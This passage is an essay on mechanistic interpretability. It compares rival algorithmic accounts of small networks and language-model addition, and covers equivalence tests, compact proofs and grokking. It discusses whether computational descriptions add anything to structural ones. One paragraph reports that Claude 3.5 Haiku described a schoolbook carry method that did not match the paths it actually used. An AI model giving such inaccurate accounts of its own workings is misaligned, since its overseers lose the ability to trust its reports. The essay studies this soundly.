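To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that had to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without running all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Across 100 networks, the program based on the coset account never guaranteed more than 0%. The program based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks and took about a third as long as an exhaustive check, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100. In many of those networks, the units didn't share a direction or some pairs of places were missing, so their account didn't apply.

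The guarantee of 0% doesn't show that the coset account is false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and that theirs may have been too pessimistic. They also proved that the way a hidden unit encodes one of its inputs fits their description exactly when it fits both of the earlier ones. Both earlier groups had therefore described individual units correctly, but were wrong, or at least incomplete, about how the units work together. The product matrix is in the hidden layer, as Chughtai and colleagues said, but the network gets it by comparing codes for places. For the networks that the third account covers, the deciding test was whether each account could explain all the weights well enough to show why the network gives the right answer.

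### Clock and pizza

Sometimes it is easier to tell two algorithms apart. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add numbers modulo 59. Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Some then turn each number into an angle and add the angles, a method that Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described and that Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. Others use what they call the pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it is in.

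Both algorithms score each possible answer c, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

```
clock:   cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza:   |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The extra factor in the second formula depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On an ordinary clock face, where w is 30 degrees, 3 + 3, 1 + 5 and 12 + 6 all end at 6. The clock algorithm scores the right answer 1 in each case, whereas the pizza algorithm scores it 1, 0.5 and 0. The pizza algorithm fails on 12 + 6 because 12 and 6 are on opposite sides of the circle, so the point halfway between them is the centre, which isn't in any slice.

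Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at constant values. They measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of inputs with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. A low ratio means that the score depends mainly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts. The ratio was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. They also checked whether small changes to the two inputs' encodings had the same effect on the output, as they should in the pizza algorithm but generally not in the clock algorithm. The similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention. When they isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

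A plausible reason for the difference is that the clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily calculate. As the researchers gradually replaced fixed attention with ordinary attention, the networks they trained switched quite sharply from pizza to clock.

The clock and pizza algorithms predict different scores even when their answers are the same, unlike the two accounts of the rearrangement networks. They also belong to different networks, so they aren't rival descriptions of the same network. But a single network can combine them, using some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. Most networks use several circles, which compensates for pairs that one circle handles badly. In the fixed-attention network, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with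 three.

These measurements compare two known candidate algorithms and don't rule out others. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers also identify the pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores, not by the exact steps that produce it. Two "pizza" networks may therefore use different steps, just as two programs may sort a list in different ways.

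### How language models add

Large language models can add two-digit numbers in a single forward pass, and researchers have described the process in several ways. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in several open models to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and makes the matching answers more likely. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and contrasted it with a general algorithm.

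In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three models, including some that Nikankin's group had studied, represent numbers on a helix. The helix combines a line that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat at intervals such as 10 or 100. They proposed that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm, using the helices for two numbers to produce the helix for their sum.

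In the same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one, so its description is poor evidence of the method it used.

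These accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 is active for one in every ten numbers, so it could help build or read a circle that repeats every 10. The helix could describe what a whole layer represents, and the heuristics how single neurons contribute to it. Claude's two paths look similar too, since one tracks size and the other tracks the last digit, but Claude is a different model and may work differently.

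The accounts would conflict if they were meant to describe the same step. If a model relies on separate heuristics, disabling a few neurons should cause errors in some sums but not others. If it rotates a single helix, damaging the circle that repeats every 10 should cause errors in the last digit for numbers of every size. An experiment could find either result, or something in between. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues found a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B that is probably spurious, which is another reason for caution.

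### When two descriptions are the same

To count the algorithms a network implements, researchers need to know when two descriptions refer to the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

By this standard, the matrix and coset accounts are different interpretations, because a single network that fits only one of them is enough to distinguish them. Chughtai and colleagues say their matrix algorithm also covers modular addition. If so, a network that adds modulo 53 implements the matrix algorithm but can't implement the coset one. Two accounts can therefore both be partly true of the same network without being equivalent.

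Nobody can examine every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva use an approximate test that doesn't require knowing the algorithms. They take two models and make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where "closer" means easier to convert with a linear map. If the two models share an algorithm, the variant and the other model should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

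The researchers tried this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand and made 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sort the list scored 0.43 on average against each other, but only 0.01 against the two that look for duplicates. The test therefore seems to detect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

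They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing sentences with the right person's name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one many times larger.

One weakness of the test is that making variants of a language model requires knowing which parts don't matter. Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits for this, but a network may have many circuits that pass the usual tests. A linear comparison could also miss an algorithm that two networks share if they encode its variables in very different ways. Finally, the test can show that two networks share an algorithm without showing which one it is.

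Sun and Toneva also tie every interpretation to a chosen level of detail. They argue that defining equivalence without specifying that level leads to absurd results. Whether two sorting algorithms count as the same therefore depends partly on how much detail the comparison includes.

### One true description, several, or none

This dependence on detail supports pluralism, the view that several descriptions of one network can be true at once. For example, a layer may contain a helix while its neurons act as heuristics. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* accepts this kind of pluralism but says it doesn't explain the paper's results, because the competing explanations differed even though they had the same purpose and followed the same rules for simplifying the network.

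Realists expect better tests to single out one description at each level of detail. The dispute about rearrangements is encouraging for them. Two accounts had each passed their proponents' tests, but Wu and colleagues studied the weights more closely and produced a third that explained both sets of findings. They wouldn't have discovered the shared codes if they had stopped once they saw that both accounts fitted the data. However, their account failed on about half the networks. A realist can say that those networks use other algorithms, or a flawed version of the same one, but has to find out which.

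Others may conclude that there is sometimes no fact about which algorithm a network uses. For example, the same gate can compute AND or OR, depending on how someone groups its voltages. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares the problem with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, and researchers who only want to predict and control a network could do the same.

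In physics, a future observation might favour one theory over another. There is less hope of this for a small network, because researchers already have all the weights and can try every intervention that their candidate algorithms describe. If two descriptions still pass, more data of the same kind won't separate them, so realists need a further requirement. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that an explanation should cover all of the network's states or give a causal reason for leaving some out. Researchers who left the two dispensable units out of an explanation of the thirteen-unit network would have to show why those units' effect on the size of the output doesn't matter.

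This requirement would eliminate explanations that leave out working parts of a network. It wouldn't decide between two explanations that cover the same parts and correctly predict the effects of the same interventions. If these differ only in wording, they are the same explanation, but if they group activations into different values, as with AND and OR, a realist has to show that something about the network makes one grouping correct.

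## Whether a computational description says more than a structural one

Even if a test singled out one way of grouping a network's activations, and therefore one algorithm, it would still be unclear what the algorithm adds to a list of the weights. Some people take the deflationary view that it adds nothing, and that "the network compares two objects" is only a convenient way of talking about weights and activations.

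The thirteen-unit network of Geiger and colleagues shows how strong this view is. Its matrices and the input determine every activation and the result of every intervention. Some interventions force the hidden units into states no input produces, and in those states the two-comparison algorithm can be wrong. A deflationist can argue that the algorithm is redundant where it agrees with the matrices and false where it doesn't. The first comparison also has no effects of its own, because two hidden units and their connections do everything it supposedly does.

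### Explaining the training instead of the result

Nobody can take in millions of weights, so a deflationist still needs some account of what understanding a network would involve. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) suggests looking at how the network came about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people who work with such code understand it well. They don't understand the trained network in anything like the same way, although they can inspect all of it.

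Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference in terms of compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short list for Go, and any short list would leave out much that could improve a player's game. Recognising objects is probably more like Go, because most of the information a trained network needs comes from a complicated world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies these facts. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, couldn't readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

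A compact account may therefore exist only for the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. Some neuroscientists hope for an intermediate description, like the temperature and pressure of a gas, which summarise the motion of its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the analogy, because gas atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting their motion, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life.

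They present this as a conjecture and accept that researchers may one day find a compact description of trained networks. Their test is whether people could use the description to write a working network without training it. The thirteen-unit network passes, since its makers chose the weights to carry out the two comparisons, but no network that recognises photographs does. Their argument also concerns everything a network has learned, taken as a whole. A language model could use a short procedure to look up facts even if the facts were incompressible, so the argument is compatible with algorithms that explain part of what a large network does.

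Simon and colleagues have since proposed a more ambitious version of the focus on training. They argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a mathematical theory that predicts overall statistics of training and performance much as physics predicts the behaviour of a gas. Deflationists could use this theory in place of algorithms, but Simon and colleagues don't propose it as a replacement. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) combines the two for small networks, studying both how a trained network uses waves to add and how training produces those waves from random starting weights.

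### Descriptions without algorithms

Researchers can also summarise a trained network without mentioning an algorithm, for example by treating it as a dynamical system, which is a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed rules. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a simulated network with 5,000 units. Its connections keep its activity within a six-dimensional space, so six changing numbers are enough to describe what all the units do together, and none of them has to be given a name such as "match" or "carry".

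This shows that a description can be far shorter than a list of units without being computational in any interesting sense. But the example doesn't clearly conflict with the causal view, because six variables and the rules for updating them also form a causal model that researchers could test with interventions, as they could an algorithm.

*Computation as Organisation* (Witte, 2026) rejects the separation between a computation and the physical process that carries it out. On this account, a system computes when its parts keep or restore certain relations to one another despite disturbances, and an algorithm is a repeatable pattern in how the system changes. If so, it makes no sense to ask what a computational description adds to a description of the system's organisation, because both describe the same thing. But Witte is writing about living systems, which use energy to maintain themselves,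 while a trained network has fixed weights and does nothing to restore them. The account would also need to specify which relations matter to distinguish a network that compares pairs from one that counts ones.

A microprocessor is a useful test case for all these approaches because engineers already know what it computes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a classic chip as if it were an unfamiliar brain. They could run any experiment on it, and they tested whether popular methods of analysing neuroscience data would explain how it processes information. The methods revealed structure in the chip's activity but didn't recover the organisation that engineers describe.

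The result shows that standard analyses can miss a system's algorithm even when researchers have complete access to the system. Someone with better methods might have worked out the algorithm from the same chip, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm is a fact beyond the chip's structure. It also doesn't show that trained networks have algorithms that better methods would find, because people designed the chip to carry out instructions and nobody designed a trained network's weights.

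### Four kinds of extra content

Someone who claims that a computational description says more than a structural one might mean that it states new facts. They might instead mean that it is shorter, that it can be used to answer questions about cases nobody has observed, or that it provides a standard for judging whether the network has made a mistake.

The deflationist is right that a computational description adds no new facts to a structural one. Once a researcher has specified an algorithm and a translation between its variables and the activations, the weights determine whether the network passes every causal test. What the inputs stand for, however, depends on the world outside the network. The other three kinds of content don't require new facts, so this doesn't settle whether the network has them.

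### Shorter descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern exists in some data if they can be described more efficiently than by listing them item by item. The description can be useful even if it gets some items wrong. A more efficient description can exist without anyone having noticed it, so on this account a computational description can be more than a convenience for human readers.

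However, which description is better depends on the data it has to cover. The rule "answer yes if the number of ones is even" is a short summary of the thirteen-unit network's sixteen answers, and arguably a better one than the two-comparison algorithm. But suppose we run the network on each of the sixteen inputs and replace the state of the third and fourth hidden units with their state on each of the sixteen inputs in turn. This gives 256 results. The two-comparison algorithm predicts all of them, whereas the counting rule has no variable that corresponds to those units. The algorithm therefore captures a pattern in how the network responds to interventions that the list of answers doesn't contain. The saving is small here because the network has only 36 weights.

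The saving grows when one description covers many networks. The hand-built network and the network that Geiger and colleagues trained on the same kind of task have different weights, but the two-comparison algorithm predicts how both respond to the right interventions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks, which process inputs one after another, rely on a few wave frequencies to add on a clock face, as transformers do. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for this kind of addition, although earlier studies found that different architectures and training settings produced different frequencies and circuits.

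If these networks do share an algorithm, listing each network's weights would be accurate but wouldn't show what they have in common. A deflationist can answer that they also share the use of few frequencies, which is only a statistic of their weights. That is true, but the statistic alone doesn't explain how the frequencies lead to the right answer.

### Shorter proofs

A more demanding test of a proposed algorithm is whether it can shorten a proof about the network. Running a network on every input proves how accurate it is, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) looks for shorter proofs about 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has only about 17 million possible inputs, so the networks can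 be run on all of them to check the shorter proofs against the true accuracy.

The transformers have a single attention head and no MLP block. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When a number increases by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4, so the largest number usually receives most of the attention. The order of the numbers has little effect.

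Each proof uses some of this account to avoid checking cases one by one, and assumes the worst about whatever the proof leaves unexplained. One proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because Gross and colleagues showed that if the model is right on all such simplified versions of an input, it must also be right on the input itself. A shorter proof treats all sufficiently small numbers together, because the model should attend only weakly to any of them.

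| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation and the last number's direct effect on the output | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Even shorter proofs give much weaker guarantees, although the models are just as accurate. The guarantee also depends on how well the account fits the model. Some proofs assume that the attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of each number. These proofs gave better guarantees for models that fit this assumption more closely, even when the proofs were equally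 long.

This is good evidence that the account compresses something real, because a false account wouldn't have made it possible to prove the models' accuracy with less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation. Wu and colleagues later used the same approach to compare explanations of networks that combine rearrangements.

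But this result also partly supports the deflationist. By far the largest saving comes from the second proof, which relies on two mostly structural facts, that the architecture divides into separate paths and that order hardly matters. Using the full account of the algorithm saves a further factor of about 16 but makes the guarantee considerably weaker.

Small errors were the main obstacle for Gross and colleagues. When they simplified several matrices separately, each simplification was nearly right, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, a network's reliability may depend partly on structure that no simple algorithm describes. They suggest that future work could estimate typical errors instead of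 assuming the worst.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

A description can also be valuable because it applies to new cases. So far we have only given the thirteen-unit network inputs of 0 and 1, but it accepts any numbers. On (5,3,7,7), the first pair differs and the second matches, so the two-comparison algorithm gives "no". The input contains no ones, so the counting rule gives "yes". The network outputs 0.02, which means "no". The two rules agree on all sixteen original inputs, but only the two-comparison algorithm predicts the network's answer here.

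The comparison rule also fails whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. On (0,1,0,1000), for example, the algorithm's answer is "yes" because both pairs differ, but the network's output is 999 − 0.99 × 1001 = 8.01, which means "no". One can predict this failure from the matrices but not from the algorithm. The deflationist can therefore insist that the structural description always predicts best, as long as someone can run the network on the input.

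That condition often doesn't hold. Nobody can run a language model on every sentence its users might type, and running it on a sentence shows what it does but not whether the answer is right. Geiger and colleagues think the value of a computational explanation depends mostly on cases like these. They grant that if someone wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time, a correct causal account would be enough, however strange its variables. But researchers see a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know about the rest and predict what will happen after further training.

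Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she has learned the general two-comparison procedure and can tell up from down, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, we should conclude that the internal state we thought recorded sameness does so only for a limited range of inputs. On their view, an algorithm is explanatory when the system can apply it to new inputs in this way.

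Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested a version of this idea on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked whether variables located using familiar inputs could help predict whether the model would answer altered inputs correctly. The alterations didn't change the task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two others might use a different currency.

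Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a variable that researchers have already located with distributed alignment search (DAS). When the task is to complete a sentence with the right name, this variable represents whether the answer is the first or second person mentioned. The researchers run the model on a new sentence and copy the variable's state into runs on several sentences that the model had completed correctly. If the model computed the position correctly for the new sentence, each of those runs should now output the name in that position in its own sentence. The more often this happens, the higher the method's estimated probability that the model's answer to the new sentence is correct.

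Huang and colleagues compared this with two methods that don't need an algorithm. The first uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The second trains a probe to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

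| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing a name, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
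| Following an instruction, prompt rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of ten such tests. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar inputs. On the price task, the probe scored 0.955 on those inputs and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. We would expect such a drop from a description that only summarises familiar data.

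The advantage was small on the multiple-choice questions, and confidence did slightly better on the familiar ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their format, so the proposed algorithm covers very little of what the model does. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's argument that compact descriptions are not possible when a task depends on many unrelated facts.

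### What a statistical summary might do

A deflationist can reply that these results only show that the statistics in the comparison weren't good enough. One version of the confidence measure did very well on longer prompts in the instruction task, scoring 0.931, but it scored 0.491 when the prompts were rephrased. A better summary of the activations might be accurate in both cases without anyone proposing an algorithm.

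Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the activations that carry the algorithm's variable. It did better than the probe at the last token in six of the ten tests and about the same in the other four. When they searched many parts of the model, they found a large number that predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but only a few that still did so on unfamiliar ones. Those few coincided with the parts that had a causal effect on the answer. So even a researcher interested only in statistics would have reason to look where the algorithm's variables are.

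However, counterfactual simulation had other advantages over the probes. It uses several additional runs of the model for each prediction, while the probes use at most one. In the name task, the researcher can also take the expected position from the new sentence. A researcher who does this already knows the right answer and is partly checking the model against it, which may help explain the nearly perfect score.

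A fairer comparison would give both sides the same familiar inputs, right answers and number of additional runs. The statistical method could then copy equally large but arbitrary parts of the activations between runs, and learn which results go with right answers. Both sides would have to settle on their methods before anyone chose the alterations. If the statistical method did equally well, the algorithm would have added nothing to the predictions beyond what the additional runs provided. If the statistical method's predictions got worse as the inputs became less familiar but the algorithm's did not, the deflationist would have to explain why. None of the rival methods that Huang and colleagues report copies activations between runs, so this remains untested.

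The results also show that finding a variable isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Variables with higher interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some states in early layers had strong causal effects but were still poor predictors, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

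### Watching an algorithm form

New cases include later stages of the same network's training. Small networks that learn modular addition often go through grokking, in which they memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly start answering them correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether knowing the final algorithm would reveal what was happening before the sudden improvement.

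"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network used five wave frequencies to turn addition into rotation around a circle, so the researchers used those frequencies to measure two losses at earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the parts of the output at those frequencies are kept. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those parts are removed. Removing them should do little damage to a network that has memorised its examples, but a lot to one that relies on the algorithm.

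| Passes through the training data | Loss on new pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

For about 8,000 passes, both measures changed while the network's ordinary performance hardly did. The algorithm was forming gradually during this time, and performance improved suddenly only as the network got rid of what it had memorised. This is a substantial gain in understanding, because anyone watching only the network's answers would have concluded that nothing was happening.

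It isn't quite a prediction, though, because the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network and so couldn't have calculated these measures during the original training. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures can't predict when the improvement will come. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied other operations and found that the most informative measure varied. For addition, it was how few frequencies dominated the weights, and for multiplication, it was whether sines or cosines dominated them.

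A deflationist can also point out that a simpler statistic changed early. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout the period when the algorithm was forming, and anyone could have calculated it without knowing about waves or circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that grokking usually comes with a fall in measures of a network's internal complexity. These statistics show that the network is changing, but not what it will be able to do afterwards. Researchers could test whether knowing the algorithm helps with forecasting by identifying the frequencies partway through training, predicting when new networks will improve, and comparing their forecasts with ones based on the size of the weights.

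### Mistakes

Unlike a structural description, a computational description provides a standard by which a network's output can be wrong. Structurally, the thirteen-unit network outputs 8.01 for (0,1,0,1000) because its weights produce that value. Under the two-comparison algorithm, the output should have meant "yes", so 8.01 is a mistake.

Whether this departure is a mistake depends on what the network is for, and the algorithm alone doesn't determine that. Witte's account doesn't determine it either, because it defines an error as a failure to preserve the system's organisation. A network that reliably gives the same wrong answer would make no error in that sense.

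Once the task is settled, however, the algorithm can help researchers find the fault. On (0,1,0,1000), the first two hidden units are at 0 and 1 and the other two are at 0 and 1,000, so the first layer correctly encodes that both pairs differ. The mistake comes from the output weights of −0.99, which do not cancel the large gap between the two differences. An engineer who knew only that the answer was wrong would have no reason to rule out the first layer as the source of the error.

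Nanda and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. A sum of five waves, the form the algorithm predicts, accounted for 95% of the variation in their network's output scores. When they replaced the actual scores with this sum, the test loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. The remaining 5% was therefore mostly noise that made the network slightly worse at addition. The weights determine that noise as exactly as the rest of the output, and only someone who knew the task and the algorithm could have told which part to remove.

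## What a claim of computation must state and which tests it must pass

Many interpretability claims are less specific than Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition. Readers can't check a paper's claim that a language model "computes the subject's number in layer 12" until they know what result would count against it. The arguments so far suggest that researchers should specify six things before they test such a claim, and that the claim should then pass five tests.

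### What researchers should specify

Researchers should first say which sense of "computes" they mean. If they mean that the network computes a function, they only need to compare inputs with outputs. A claim about an algorithm also needs evidence about the steps in between, and a claim about information needs a reason to think that an internal state is about one thing rather than another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have been tempted to treat information they could recover from a model as information the model used.

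Researchers should also say which network they are describing, because they often study a substitute. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features and then reconstructs the activations from the list. Jack Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's two paths for addition using a more elaborate substitute for the model's MLP blocks. A substitute can give the same answers as the original but work differently. A new network trained to imitate the sixteen answers of Geiger and colleagues' thirteen-unit network might learn to count the ones, and a correct description of it would then be false of the original. Training the substitute to match the original's activations as well makes this less likely, but the match is rarely perfect and the missing part may matter. Researchers can guard against this by repeating their interventions in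 the original network.

The algorithm needs named variables and a rule for each. "The model tracks number" names a variable but gives no rule for how the model uses it. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) presents its interpretation as a program that anyone can run. The small transformer it studies decides whether five true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy ten conditions at once, and it is right on 99.76% of test cases. In the program, the first layer works out what each condition requires, and the second checks the conditions against different settings of the variables, of which only 32 are possible.

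Researchers also need to specify which alignment maps they allow and how complex these can be. In the thirteen-unit network, researchers using a map that can test two values for equality would find the first comparison in the input layer as well as in the first hidden layer, because the map itself would do the comparing. A weighted sum can recover the comparison only from the hidden layer, by adding the two units' activations. The limit on maps therefore affects where researchers locate the comparison.

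Finally, researchers should say which inputs the claim covers and what would count as an error. The two-comparison algorithm describes the small network correctly when the inputs are 0s and 1s, but not when they are (0,1,0,1000). If researchers don't specify the range of inputs, they can dismiss any failure as outside it. If they don't specify the task, they can't tell whether a mismatch is the network's mistake or a mistake in their description of it.

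### Changing the variables

The most direct test is to intervene on the algorithm's variables, first singly and then together, and compare the network's answers with the algorithm's. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows why single interventions aren't enough. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in a region on each side of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't. Someone who had silenced only one side at a time might have concluded that the plan didn't depend on this region, because each side could restore the other. Transformers can have similar backups, since later components partly compensate when researchers disable some attention heads.

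Finding that a part affects behaviour doesn't show what the part does. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect isn't a good guide to the region's function. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance from causal role. To establish a role, researchers have to predict which later quantities will change, how they will change, and which will stay the same.

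Even a perfect score on these interventions can come from a parasite feature, or from a layer that only holds copies of the inputs. A low score isn't conclusive either. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss a causal structure that exists.

### Replacing parts without changing the answer

Some published standards instead check that certain replacements make no difference to the output. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations one can replace without affecting behaviour. If the later layers of the thirteen-unit network use the first two hidden units only to determine whether the first pair matches, then replacing those units' activations with those from any other input with the same relation in its first pair should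 not change the answer. On (1,0,1,1), the two units are at (1,0). Replacing them with (0,1), from the input (0,1,0,0), leaves the answer at "no", as the hypothesis predicts. Redwood Research used the method to refine accounts of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

Causal scrubbing catches hypotheses that leave out something the network uses, but it can accept a variable that the network doesn't contain. Suppose someone claims that the first hidden layer records the number of ones in the input, when it doesn't. The claim still passes, because any two inputs with the same number of ones have the same right answer, so replacing the whole layer's state on one with its state on the other never changes the network's answer.

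The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues would detect this. Palumbo and colleagues divide the network and the program into corresponding steps, and require one translation from activations to the program's variables and another back. Each of the following conditions must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is the error rate the researchers accept.

| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
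| Prefix equivalence | the network's translated state and the program's state, when both have run from the start to a given step |
| Component equivalence | the results of a single step, when the program starts that step from the network's own translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | the network's original output and its output when the program does all the steps up to a given point |
| Component replaceability | the network's original output and its output when the program does only one of the steps |

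Prefix equivalence rules out the claim about counting. Inputs with different numbers of ones can leave the hidden layer in the same state, so no translation can recover the right count on more than ten of the sixteen inputs. The two prefix axioms also reveal errors that accumulate from step to step. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the modular addition algorithm resembles a test of the two component axioms and doesn't cover accumulated errors.

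But these axioms can miss mistakes that interventions would catch. In the second hidden layer of the thirteen-unit network, the third unit records whether the first pair differs, and the fourth does the same for the second pair. If we read both comparisons from these two units and set all four units when translating back, we satisfy every axiom with no errors. Yet patching the fourth unit alone gives the wrong answer in three out of four cases, so that unit doesn't play the role of B₂. If each step is a whole layer, the axioms don't test what each part of the layer does. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but accept that they may not always be sufficient.

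In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. They tried the tests on six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into a model by hand met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Researchers can use tests like these to show that they have found the right parts, but not to show what those parts compute.

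### Controls, rivals and paths

Researchers should repeat their method on an untrained network and on a network that fails the task. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as high on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained transformers. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything. If an alignment map works on a network that fails the task, the map may be doing the task itself, as happened with the smallest Pythia models. Passing both controls shows that the result depends on the network's training and its ability to do the task, but the network may still not use the variable the way the algorithm does.

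Several algorithms can pass the same tests, so a result supports one over the others only if the others would have produced a different result. For example, the sign changes that seemed to confirm the coset account had the same effects in networks that couldn't be using cosets. Comparing rival algorithms guards against this mistake, but it can't rule out an algorithm nobody has thought of.

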